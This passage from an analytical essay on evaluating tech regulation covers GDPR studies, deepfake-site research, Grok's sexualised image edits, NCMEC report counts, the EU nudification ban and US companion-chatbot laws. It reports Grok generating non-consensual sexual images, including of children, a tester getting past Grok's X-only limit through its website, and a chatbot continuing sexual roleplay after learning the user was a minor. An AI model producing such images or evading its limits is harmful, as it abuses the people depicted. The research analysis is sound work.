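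That comparison is weak evidence, because students answering a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what a whole continent would pay, and compliance is only one of the costs. But it shows that the benefits, which most studies leave out, could be larger than some of the costs they include.

### The defenders' reply

*Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2025) reviews the research on laws that restrict tracking for advertising, and argues that it does not support the industry's case against regulation. The paper argues that most studies measure short-term costs to particular firms, and that one firm's loss may be another's gain. It also argues that people misquote the results, for example by repeating the 12% fall in recorded page views without mentioning that some of those views still happened but were no longer recorded. Finally, it argues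 that a business that fails without tracking data may have been selling poor products at high prices, and that its customers are better off if so.

Estimates of how much publishers lose without cookies vary widely. When Google turned off cookies for a random group of users, publishers earned 52% less on average. But the test covered only what Google paid them, and they could have sold the same advertising space elsewhere. A study of a large media company found that cookies raised its revenue by as little as 4%.

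The review is convincing that critics have overstated the costs, but less convincing that the benefits are large. It cites some evidence that targeted advertising exposes consumers to higher prices, worse products and more fraud, but acknowledges that researchers still need broader and more rigorous studies. It also treats Apple's app store as an example of a market adapting, because the number of apps fell after Apple began requiring them to ask permission for tracking in 2021, then rose above its earlier level. Like the return of website vendors in 2018, this is weak evidence without an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Cheyre also co-wrote the Apple study, and Johnson's review likewise covers his own work.

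Other defenders blame weak enforcement. Access Now's *Six Years of the GDPR* (2024), a report by a digital rights group, criticises the spread of "pay or consent" schemes, in which people must pay for a service or accept tracking. If companies have been evading the law, studies of its first years measure the effects of a weak version. Johnson, arguing from the other side, has similarly called what he studied "GDPR lite", and expects full compliance to cost businesses more. The benefits would presumably be larger too, so the existing studies can't show whether stricter enforcement would be worthwhile.

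Researchers could measure the benefits better by controlling what people see. Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varies the design of consent banners to measure how it affects visitors' welfare. Random assignment makes the groups comparable from the start, which no study of the law's introduction could ensure. The experiment can show which banners serve people best, but not what would have happened if the EU had never passed the law.

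## Bans and blocks on AI-made sexual images

The GDPR changed how many visitors websites could record. Rules against AI-made sexual images similarly affect how much harm researchers can measure, because researchers know about these images mainly from the posts they collect and the reports companies send. Most of the evidence comes from two events. In spring 2025 the US Congress passed a law that covers sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), and a leading site for sharing them closed around the same time. In January 2026 the social network X limited its chatbot Grok after users had used it to undress women in photographs.

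### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and MrDeepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime in the US to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images when someone reports them. The House passed the bill on 28 April 2025 and it became law on 19 May. The removal duty started a year later.

MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May, a week after the House vote. The site said it closed because a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. The timing suggests that the law played a part, but nobody has confirmed it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the vote and the closure as a single event, so it cannot separate their effects. Its data end in September 2025, so it also cannot test the removal duty.

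They collected weekly posts from three sites that host sexual deepfakes. One is 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the other two are pornographic forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. On each site they compared the sections where people share or request deepfakes with a synthetic control, here a mix of the site's other sexual sections weighted to match the deepfake section before the vote. Comparing sections within one site has an advantage, because a redesign or a seasonal dip affects all of them.

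| Section | Posts per week, compared with the synthetic control | Rank in the placebo test |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The placebo test measures how far each section departed from its own control after the vote, relative to before, and ranks the deepfake section among the ordinary ones. Ranking first of 51 is strong evidence that something unusual happened, but ranking first of ten is weaker evidence, because a given section would do so by chance one time in ten.

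The increases are large. Website A's deepfake section averaged about 1,500 posts a week over the whole study, so an extra 737 is about half the average. On 4chan, the researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the requests section and found that 86% asked for a deepfake, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, classmates and colleagues. The 4chan increase is harder to interpret because the site was offline from 14 to 25 April and was still recovering when the House voted.

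Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure did not suppress deepfake activity and mainly moved it between sites. The first claim is about what would have happened without the law and the closure, and the second is about displacement. The evidence for each has a different weakness.

### What the other sections cannot show

The comparison sections contain mostly conventional pornography, so the synthetic control estimates deepfake posting as if it had followed the trend in the rest of the site. But AI image and video tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would increase the number of deepfakes without affecting, say, a section of vintage photographs. Suppose better tools alone would have added 1,000 posts a week to Website A's deepfake section, and the law and the closure prevented 263 of them. The study would report a rise of 737 posts a week, even though the law and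 the closure had reduced posting.

The results from Website B fit this explanation. The site's "AI-generated" section grew, but that label was new and covers anything made with AI, including images of people who do not exist. The "Fakes" label, for images altered to look like someone else, is closer to what the law targets, and it did not clearly diverge from its control. A general boom in AI images would produce this pattern whether or not the law had any effect. Users may also have stopped using the riskier labels, as the researchers acknowledge.

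Website A's growth began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to a 16 March deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. When they moved the start of the event back to that date, the average gap barely changed, from 737 posts a week to 763, which they treat as a sign that the result is robust. But something was already pushing posting up before the event they set out to study, and better tools are at least as likely a cause as anticipation.

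### Whether activity moved while the total fell

Even a perfect estimate for three forums would not show what happened to deepfakes overall. People who used the closed site could increase activity on the others while the total fell. With invented numbers, if 40% of the closed site's posting moves and the rest stops:

| Posts per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed site | 1,000 | 0 |
| The three forums that researchers watch | 3,000 | 3,400 |
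| Total | 4,000 | 3,400 |

The forums gain 13%, but the total falls by 15%. A researcher who collected data only from the forums would report that the closure had backfired.

The real figures allow a rough test of this. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts and 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes over its lifetime of about seven years, an average of roughly 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained 737 a week. For the combined total to have fallen, MrDeepfakes would have had to lose more than that, over five times its average. It may well have been busier at the end than in its early years, but probably not by that much.

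The contributor figures support a similar conclusion. Website A gained about 111 newly active contributors a week over 23 weeks, or about 2,560 in all, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. "Newly active" means that someone had not posted for two months, so the same person can count twice. Even so, people moving from the closed site cannot account for most of the increase. The total number of posts probably did rise, but the contributor figures make it harder to describe the result as activity shifting between sites. Growth that would have happened anyway better explains most of the increase.

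The number of views may matter most to victims, but nobody has counted them. MrDeepfakes was the top search result for celebrity deepfakes, so it presumably had far more viewers than contributors. If casual viewers stopped looking when it closed, fewer people may have seen such images even as more people posted them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that their figures understate total engagement because they leave out viewers. That is true of the three forums, but leaving out the closed site's viewers could hide a fall in engagement.

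MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after the discussion site Reddit banned its deepfake community in 2018. Closing one site may therefore reduce viewing only briefly, until another site becomes easy to find, and a study would need at least a year of traffic data to test this.

### Grok before the limits

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which, like X, is owned by Elon Musk. Users can address it in a public post on X, and it replies publicly. In December 2025 xAI added image editing, and people began asking Grok to remove or shrink women's clothing in photographs. Grok posted the results directly on X, whereas users of earlier tools had to share the images themselves.

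Estimates of the scale vary widely. A 24-hour analysis that Bloomberg reported in early January 2026 found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of 3 million images over 11 days (about 11,400 an hour), including 23,000 of children. *Grok'd*, by CIR, a research group that investigates online abuse, reports 1,641 image requests between 10:59 and 11:59 on 7 January, nearly all of them abusive.

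Each of these figures measures something different, so they do not contradict one another. CIR counted requests, not images, and could search only for certain keywords, so its number is a minimum. The other two estimates cover different days, and researchers do not agree on what counts as "sexualised". Comparing CIR's figure with a later count by a different method could therefore show a rise or fall caused entirely by the change in method.

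On 9 January, X restricted image generation through the Grok account on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said it had technical measures to stop that account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block such images in places where they were illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether.

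### Testing a tool and counting its use

After the limits were introduced, some people tested whether Grok would still make the images. Others measured something different, the number of images users were making.

| | Test | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the tool still do it? | How often do people get it to do so? |
| Method | submit requests and record the replies | sample what users request and receive |
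| Link in the chain | compliance and access | use |
| Common error | too few attempts, or only obvious wording | a fall in interest mistaken for a successful block |

In a quick test after the first limit, a CIR staff member opened Grok's own website, which needed no login, and got Grok to edit a childhood photo of themselves to show them in a bikini. The limit applied only to Grok on X, so one successful test was enough to show that the safeguard did not cover every way of using Grok.

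A refusal proves much less. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Grok declined when a Euronews reporter asked it for a sexual image on 20 January. If a tool complies with one such request in 20, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time, and a tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once. Grok also told the reporter that it could not reliably make such images, but a chatbot's description of its own rules is poor evidence of how it behaves.

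The day before, the non-profit AI Forensics had analysed 2,000 user conversations and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This shows that Grok was still making sexual images, but not how common they were, because the share depends on where the conversations came from. If they came from a feature that people use mainly for sexual images, the share will be high even if hardly anyone uses that feature.

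The most careful count is in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, November 2026). The researchers collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images in 50,041. Software flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

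The missing conversations could matter, because users or X may have deleted the worst images. If all 1,436 missing conversations had been abusive, the share would be 5.8%, so the true figure for this sample is probably between 3% and 6%, leaving aside classification errors.

The study shows that the limits did not stop the abuse on X. It cannot show whether they reduced it, as the researchers acknowledge, because every conversation in the sample dates from after both limits. In January, AI Forensics had reported that more than half of 20,000 Grok images showed people in "minimal attire". Comparing that figure with the study's 3% does not establish a fall of more than 90%, because the January figure counts any person in skimpy clothing, while the 3% counts only cases where a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied.

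The sexualised share of Grok's image conversations nevertheless very likely fell. At 6,700 an hour, Grok would have been posting about 160,000 sexualised images a day in January. If these had made up 3% of its image conversations, as they did in February and March, it would have needed more than 5 million image conversations a day. Only 2.5% of its conversations produced an image, so it would have needed about 210 million conversations a day in total. Even if the January definition of "sexualised" was five times as broad, the total would be about 42 million a day, which seems far too many for one chatbot account.

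How much of the fall to credit to the limits is another matter. The number of images depends on two things:

images made = attempts × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose users made 1,000 attempts an hour in early January and half succeeded, producing 500 images. By March, attempts have fallen to 100 an hour as interest fades, and a weak block lets 40% through, producing 40 images. The count has fallen by 92%, although the success rate has only dropped from 50% to 40%. A strict block that let through 10% of the original 1,000 attempts would leave 100 images, so it would appear less effective.

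Fontana and colleagues cannot separate the two factors because they studied only conversations in which Grok produced an image, which leaves out refusals. They also could not observe Grok's website or private chats. Users who moved there after January would have dropped out of the count while still making the same images, and the limits encouraged this substitution.

The nine most active requesters accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. If X had suspended them, the count could have fallen by 20% without any change in what the tool would do.

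X has the records that would settle most of this, including refusals, users' locations and whether they paid. Researchers could use them to compare places where X blocked the images with places where it did not. The Delft team asked for data on Grok in late 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a right to request public platform data, but X refused.

### The rise in hotline reports

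A much better measure appears to exist for images of children, because US law requires online companies to report suspected abuse material they find. The reports go to the CyberTipline, a hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the yearly totals of reports connected with AI. Amazon publishes its own figures, and a letter discussed below gives its total for 2024.

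| Year | AI-related reports | From Amazon's AI services | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | – | – |
| 2024 | 67,000 | at most 30,759 | at least 36,000 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million | 1,098,047 | about 400,000 |
| 2026 | no total by early December | – | – |

According to published totals, AI-related reports rose 22-fold between 2024 and 2025. About three-quarters of that rise came from Amazon's scans of training data, not from reports of AI-made images. Amazon scanned pictures and videos from the public web before training its models on them, and reported anything that resembled known abuse material.

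Amazon also set its scanner to flag doubtful matches. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports and retracted the other 99.6% as false alarms. NCMEC still includes them in the 1.5 million on its page, although it says they contained no information anyone could act on.

Companies that report child abuse images may tick a box marked "Generative AI" because a user made an abusive image with AI, typed a request for one, or uploaded an old one to a chatbot, or because the company found an old image in its training data. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that AI images of child abuse were flooding the internet, citing 485,000 reports in six months, of which 380,000 were Amazon's. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, points out that Amazon's reports, and therefore at least 78% of the total, involved no AI-made material, and that a press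 release for a US Senate bill repeated the claim. The public did not learn what the figure meant until a Bloomberg investigation in January 2026.

Without Amazon, reports still rose between six-fold and eleven-fold in 2025, depending on how many of Amazon's 2024 reports carried the AI label. But these reports also cover different kinds of activity. NCMEC lists just over 7,000 reports of users making or possessing AI-made abuse images, and 30,000 of users trying to make them from an uploaded file and a written prompt. In another 145,000, users put an existing abuse file through an AI tool without a written prompt. NCMEC could not tell what role AI had played in at least 133,000 more. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts that last figure above 200,000.

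NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-made images and videos among the files they received from 2023 to 2025. Companies had labeled only about 11,000 files as AI-made, so their labels miss most of what trained staff find. A company that trained its moderators better could therefore report many more AI-made images even in a year when its users made fewer.

### Reporting bias in one equation

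The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = harm × share detected × share reported

The number of reports depends on how many abusive images there are, what share of them companies detect, and what share of the detected images they report. If a new law halves the number of images but also triples the share of detected images that companies report, reports will rise by 50%, assuming companies detect the same share as before.

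| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Detected (half of incidents) | 500 | 250 |
| Share of detected incidents reported | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 100 | 150 |

Reports rise by half (½ × 3 = 1.5) even though the law has worked. A ban usually comes with publicity, new reporting duties and nervous companies, so it tends to increase the last two factors just as it is supposed to reduce the first.

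A 2024 US law, the REPORT Act, required companies to report child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. Trafficking reports to NCMEC's hotline rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law, and trafficking itself almost certainly did not increase tenfold in a year.

The number once fell in the EU for a similar reason. In late 2020, privacy rules made companies unsure whether they could legally scan private messages, and reports from EU accounts dropped by 58% in 18 weeks, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK body that finds and removes abuse images. The IWF campaigns for the scanning, but it is surely right that abuse did not fall by more than half in four months.

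False reports need a separate term in the calculation because they involve no harm to multiply. Amazon's 1.09 million retracted reports would still be in the total even if nobody had abused a child that year.

An analyst who can't measure detection and reporting can look for figures where both probably stayed the same, such as reports from one company that used the same scanner throughout. Reports from victims don't depend on company scanning. In the UK, children reported about 420 suspected fake sexual images of themselves to the Report Remove service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The increase is probably real, though some of it may come from more children hearing of the service.

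The IWF's analysts also assessed 6,310 AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026, up from about 4,500 in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would be 2.8 times the 2025 total. The 40% rise usually reported compares six months with twelve. The counts depend on where and how hard the analysts search, so they are a better guide to the direction of change than to its size.

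### What could judge the EU ban

The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, in force since 2 December 2026, applies to people who use such a system as well as to those who sell or supply it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The evidence for judging whether the ban worked consists of records that will still exist in 2028 and observations that someone had to make before the ban began.

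| Evidence | Link in the chain | Did anyone need to collect it before 2 December? |
|---|---|---|
| The same test requests to a fixed list of apps, from inside and outside the EU | compliance, access | yes, because nobody can test how an app behaved last month |
| Visits to nudification sites and app downloads, by country | use | no, traffic firms keep old estimates |
| Posts on forums that keep their archives | use | no |
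| Posts on forums that delete them within days, such as 4chan | use | yes, unless someone archived them |
| Surveys asking people whether anyone has made such an image of them | harm | yes, since people misremember dates |
| Hotline and police records | harm | no, but analysts need to know how reporting changed |

The first row is nearly empty. Mantzarlis and Shultz tested ten sites on the day the ban began, and six produced a nude for free. The same sites can be retested, and a fall from six would be informative. But there is no matching test from the months before, when some providers may already have changed their systems in preparation. There is also no test from outside the EU, which is needed to tell whether a site stopped because of the ban or went out of business.

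X said in January that it would block Grok's sexualised images of real people wherever they were illegal, so the new ban should have extended that block across the EU. Sending Grok identical requests from, say, Germany and Switzerland in November and again in December would have shown whether it did, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

Two of the studies above could provide partial baselines for measuring use. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have released their data and code, so researchers could extend their series for the two forums that keep old posts. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 deepfake images and videos from 4chan's requests section between 27 January and 8 March 2026, and could do so again with the same software. Neither study records where users live, so a repeat might not detect the effect of the EU ban. If a fifth of the people asking for deepfakes were in the EU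 and the ban stopped half of them, requests would fall by only 10%, which ordinary fluctuation could easily hide.

The ban may also miss much of what these forums contain. Cui and colleagues found that most of the material came from openly available models, which people can run on their own computers. A law aimed at providers can remove an easy-to-use app from the market, which may matter a great deal to a 14-year-old whose classmates have no technical skill, but it does much less about the experienced users who fulfil requests on 4chan. An evaluation should therefore measure school pupils' experiences separately from forum activity, because the ban could help pupils without changing much on the forums.

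The best evidence on harm would be a survey that asked teenagers the same questions before and after the ban, in several EU countries and several countries outside the EU. Hotline data are a poor substitute here because the EU's legal cover for scanning private messages lapsed from 3 April to 31 July 2026. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would continue to scan, so any dip in reports may have been smaller than in 2020. But if other services stopped, reports will have been unusually low in the spring and recovered in the autumn, and a simple comparison of 2026 with 2027 could show a rise unrelated to the ban.

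Comparison countries are also hard to choose. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, count 63 US state laws on intimate deepfakes in addition to the federal one, and the UK has its own offences. Comparing the EU with either country would estimate what the ban adds to rules like theirs, which is smaller than its effect compared with having no rules. If app makers add safeguards everywhere in response to the ban, the comparison would miss that benefit too.

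Ding and colleagues also suggest other sources of evidence by mapping 11 kinds of technology that help people make and spread these images, including app stores, search engines, advertising networks and payment processors. Advertising and payment records would show whether nudification businesses were losing European customers. Companies usually keep these records for years, so regulators could still obtain them for the months before the ban, but outside researchers mostly cannot.

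The ban's effects may begin later than its starting date. The European Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on guidelines about what the ban requires, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Some providers will presumably wait for the final guidelines before changing anything, so an evaluator who compares November with December could find no effect even if the ban starts to work in the spring.

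## Companion chatbots and minors in the United States

Almost nobody tested nudification apps before the EU's ban on them began. US states could still have data collected on companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend, romantic partner or fictional character would, before their new rules start. New York's rules for minors start on 1 January 2027, and nine other states' laws take effect during that year. As of early December 2026, researchers have a few weeks to record how teenagers use these services before New York's rules start, and perhaps longer in the other states.

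### What Character.AI closed to minors

Character.AI, where people chat with more than 10 million user-created characters, restricted minors before most states did. Families filed several lawsuits accusing the company of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, which it later settled. Fortune (2025) reported that on 29 October 2025 the company announced it would end "open-ended" chats between its characters and users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited minors to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. It also promised them other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters, and introduced a new age-checking system.

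The restriction affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A year later, US state attorneys general claimed that the company held data on more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The 2.1 million accounts amount to about one for every ten Americans aged 13 to 17. This isn't a count of teenagers who used the service, because some people had several accounts or had stopped using theirs, and some children had registered as adults.

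False ages also make it hard to tell how well the restriction worked. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, describes the company's age enforcement as weak and easy to evade by signing up with a false age, but its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal. A teenager who opened a new account as a 19-year-old would appear in the company's figures as one fewer minor and one more adult.

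### What its users did next

Nobody appears to have measured where Character.AI's teenage users went. They may have stopped using chatbots, lied about their age, switched to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, or moved to a companion app with fewer limits.

The public data can't distinguish these outcomes. Sherwood News noted that the traffic firm Similarweb does not report under-18s separately. Surveys could distinguish them only if they asked the same question before and after the ban. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,458 US teenagers between 25 September and 9 October 2025, just before the announcement, so it has a usable baseline. Other surveys define chatbots differently. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) counts Character.AI and ChatGPT together, so a teenager who moved from one to the other would show no change. The child-safety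 group Common Sense Media told its respondents to leave out homework helpers, according to a presentation by Robb. Comparing these two surveys would mostly measure the difference in wording.

Researchers can also still collect Reddit posts. *What Parents Can See* (2026) searched teenagers' and parents' forums for the names of companion services, including Replika, Talkie, Chai, PolyBuzz and Janitor AI. Counting the same names before and after November 2025 might reveal a large move to one of these services. But people also mention an app to complain about it, and forums change for other reasons. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that the types of Reddit community it compared drifted apart by up to 0.3 log points a year, or about 35%, with no event to cause it, so a smaller shift after the bar would be weak evidence of such a move.

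In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, some users said age restrictions took away something that helped them cope. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives, and some supported limits on sexual content. Character.AI apologised to its teenage users and offered emotional support tools, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. These accounts show that the restrictions upset some people, but not how many or for how long.

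The company's later troubles make a simple before-and-after comparison even less useful. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on press reports of the chief executive's court declaration, says the company introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and moved to cheaper models. Any of these changes could have driven users away. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service would close if nobody made a suitable bid.

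A buyer has since won the auction. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), no under-18 accounts or data will pass to the buyer, and the company expects to complete the sale around 31 December, the day before New York's law starts. Excluding those accounts is sensible for privacy, but they probably contain the best record of what minors did in the weeks around the bar. Before the company deletes anything, the court could have it save weekly totals of use by age and state, without any conversations. The court could also have the company count new adult accounts opened on devices that minors had used, which would give the first real estimate of how many teenagers got round the bar.

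### Twelve states, thirteen laws

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts and referring them to crisis services. New York added a second law in October. The table gives the laws' other main duties.

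| State | Start | Main further duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | none specific to minors |
| California | January 2026 | no sexually explicit material for known minors, and a break reminder every three hours |
| Hawaii | in force by September 2026 | protections for minors, and evidence-based methods of measuring suicidal thoughts |
| New York, second law | 1 January 2027 | a dozen "unsafe" features banned for under-18s |
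| Colorado | 2027 | protections for minors, reasonable efforts to estimate age, and further steps for users in repeated crisis |
| Georgia | 2027 | as Colorado, but age estimation only where the risk of sexual content justifies it |
| Connecticut | 2027 | no companion chatbot for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Oregon | 2027 | protections for minors, and clinical best practice for users who remain suicidal |
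| Washington | 2027 | protections for minors, and no chatbot may claim to any user that it is human |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | protections for minors, covering any bot that simulates human conversation |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | none specific to minors |

The protections for minors mostly require "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that reward a child for staying online. Providers must usually apply them only when they know, or have reason to know, that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks users their age may have to do little.

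New York's second law goes further by barring a companion chatbot from suggesting to a child that it has emotions or a real relationship with them, flattering them, or encouraging secrecy. Levy reported a policy analyst's concern that several of these categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

### Which states to compare, and until when

An evaluation could compare the ten states whose rules start in 2027 with states that have none. It should leave out California and Hawaii because the effects of their laws may still be changing, which can hide an effect when laws start at different times. At least seven other states have laws on therapy chatbots, and excluding them as well leaves about 31 comparison states. States whose laws start late in 2027 can also serve as comparisons until those laws take effect.

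The comparison group will probably shrink quickly. State legislatures reconvene in early 2027, and some may copy New York or California. Virginia considered two chatbot bills in 2026, and *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by its legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), recommended trying again. Virginia's new laws normally take effect on 1 July, so the state may be a clean comparison for only six months. A federal law could eliminate the whole comparison group at once. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, offer minors crisis resources and remind them to take breaks.

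New York needs a separate analysis because it already had a weaker law. Comparing it with Pennsylvania in 2027 would estimate what the second law added, assuming the effect of the first had settled by then.

Because the laws differ so much, a single average effect could describe none of them. Suppose Connecticut's rule reduced minors' time on companion chatbots by 30% and Rhode Island's disclosure rule did nothing. The average reduction would be 15%, but a legislator in a third state couldn't use that figure to decide which law to copy. Researchers could group the states by the type of duty their laws impose before seeing any results, but some groups would contain only one or two states. Researchers could then easily mistake the effect of a local scandal or a change in school phone rules for an effect of the law.

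### Checking whether the product changed

Companies might not change their products state by state, or on the day a law starts. Character.AI's bar applied nationwide. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 19 August 2026, and automatically gives a teen account to registered users whom its system detects as under 18 (Koh, 2026, *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*). Eight states sued OpenAI in October, which gives it another reason to change its products everywhere.

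A new teen mode does not prove compliance either. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that most of its safeguards failed.

Before comparing teenagers, researchers should therefore compare the products. Adult testers could open accounts registered to 15-year-olds in New York and in several states without a law, then hold the same scripted conversations with each chatbot in December and again in February. Some scripts should reveal the user's age only midway, because one user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reported that a chatbot continued a sexual roleplay after being told the user was underage. The testers should write down in advance what counts as flattery or encouraging secrecy. They also need to hold many conversations. If a chatbot breaks no rule in 200 of them, its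 true failure rate in such conversations is probably below 1.5%.

| What testers find in February | What the company probably did | What a state comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot changed in New York only | complied there | the effect of the law |
| It changed the same way in every state | applied New York's rule everywhere | little or no effect, even if the law caused the change |
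| It already met the rules in December and has not changed | complied early, or never broke them | little or no effect, even if the law caused an earlier change |
| It broke the rules in December and still does | failed to comply | no effect, correctly |

In the second and third rows, spillover or early compliance has removed the untreated group. Researchers could then compare teenagers just under 18 with people just over 18, as in the studies of gaming limits, because a nationwide teen mode still applies only to those under 18. The companies' age estimates will put some people in the wrong group. The comparison would also measure what the teen mode does, but not whether a state law caused the company to introduce it.

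A comparison between states may also miss part of the laws' effect if companies change their products before the laws begin. Suppose teenagers spend 60 minutes a week on a chatbot in July. A nationwide teen mode cuts that to 50 in August, and New York's law cuts it to 45 in that state in January. Comparing New York with other states gives an effect of five minutes, whether the baseline is July or December. If the company built the teen mode because it expected the state laws, the laws' real effect in New York is up to 15 minutes. A longer baseline doesn't correct the estimate, but it would show the August drop, and company documents from the lawsuits might explain it.

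### Whom to follow, and what to record

General surveys are too small to evaluate the laws. The ten states with rules starting in 2027 have about 18% of the US population, so roughly 260 of Pew's 1,458 teenagers would live there. If a fifth of teenagers used companion chatbots weekly, repeating such a survey after a year could reliably detect only a fall of about 11 percentage points or more, which is over half of that weekly use.

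Researchers would do better to find regular users before the laws start and follow them. With 500 regular users in the restricted states and 500 elsewhere, a study could detect a difference of about nine percentage points in the share who had stopped. If one in ten teenagers is a regular user, that equals about one point among all teenagers, and researchers would have to screen about 10,000 teenagers to find the 1,000 users. They can't easily do this after the laws start, because teenagers would have to remember, and admit, what they used before.

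| Outcome | Best data | Must collection begin before the law? | What a two-year study could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | the same test conversations in several states | yes | fairly clear results for each product |
| Time on companion chatbots | tracking software on teenagers' phones and computers | yes | a moderate fall |
| Moves to other services | the same software, covering apps and websites | yes | large moves, and roughly where users went |
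| Distress | the same questionnaire for the same teenagers | yes | a moderate average change |
| Help-seeking | survey questions and crisis-line records | yes for surveys, no for records | a change whose meaning is unclear |
| Suicide | death records | no | only an implausibly large change |

The software has to record general assistants as well as companion apps. JCOTS argues that policy should not distinguish them, because people also use general assistants for companionship. A teenager's move from Character.AI to ChatGPT could be an improvement if ChatGPT handles a crisis better, or it could just move the problem to another service. Time records alone would not distinguish these outcomes, so the questionnaire should ask teenagers what they use each service for.

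A study can measure changes in distress if it surveys the same people each time. If their scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, which is plausible for a depression questionnaire, 500 users in each group would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, or less than one point on a typical 27-point scale. Losing a companion may make some teenagers feel worse in the first month even if they are better off after a year, so a single follow-up could make the restriction look more harmful or more helpful than it was.

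Changes in how often teenagers seek help are hard to interpret. The laws require chatbots to refer people in crisis to services such as the 988 lifeline, so more calls from New York teenagers could mean that the referrals work or that more teenagers are in distress. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by asking callers what led them to call.

### Why suicide counts cannot settle it

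Teenagers' suicides prompted much of this legislation, so people will use suicide statistics to judge it. Those statistics almost certainly can't show whether a single state's law worked, because the number of deaths is too small to reveal an effect of the size the law could have.

Suppose a state records 80 suicides a year among young people. This number is an assumption for the sake of the calculation, and analysts would replace it with the state's own count. Even if the underlying risk never changed, the yearly count would typically vary by about √80, or 9. The difference between two years varies more, by about √(80 + 80), or 12.6. For a study to have 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual 5% significance level, the true change must be about 2.8 times as large as this. That is 35 deaths, or 44% of 80. In general, if N is the number of deaths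 in each period:

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ N)

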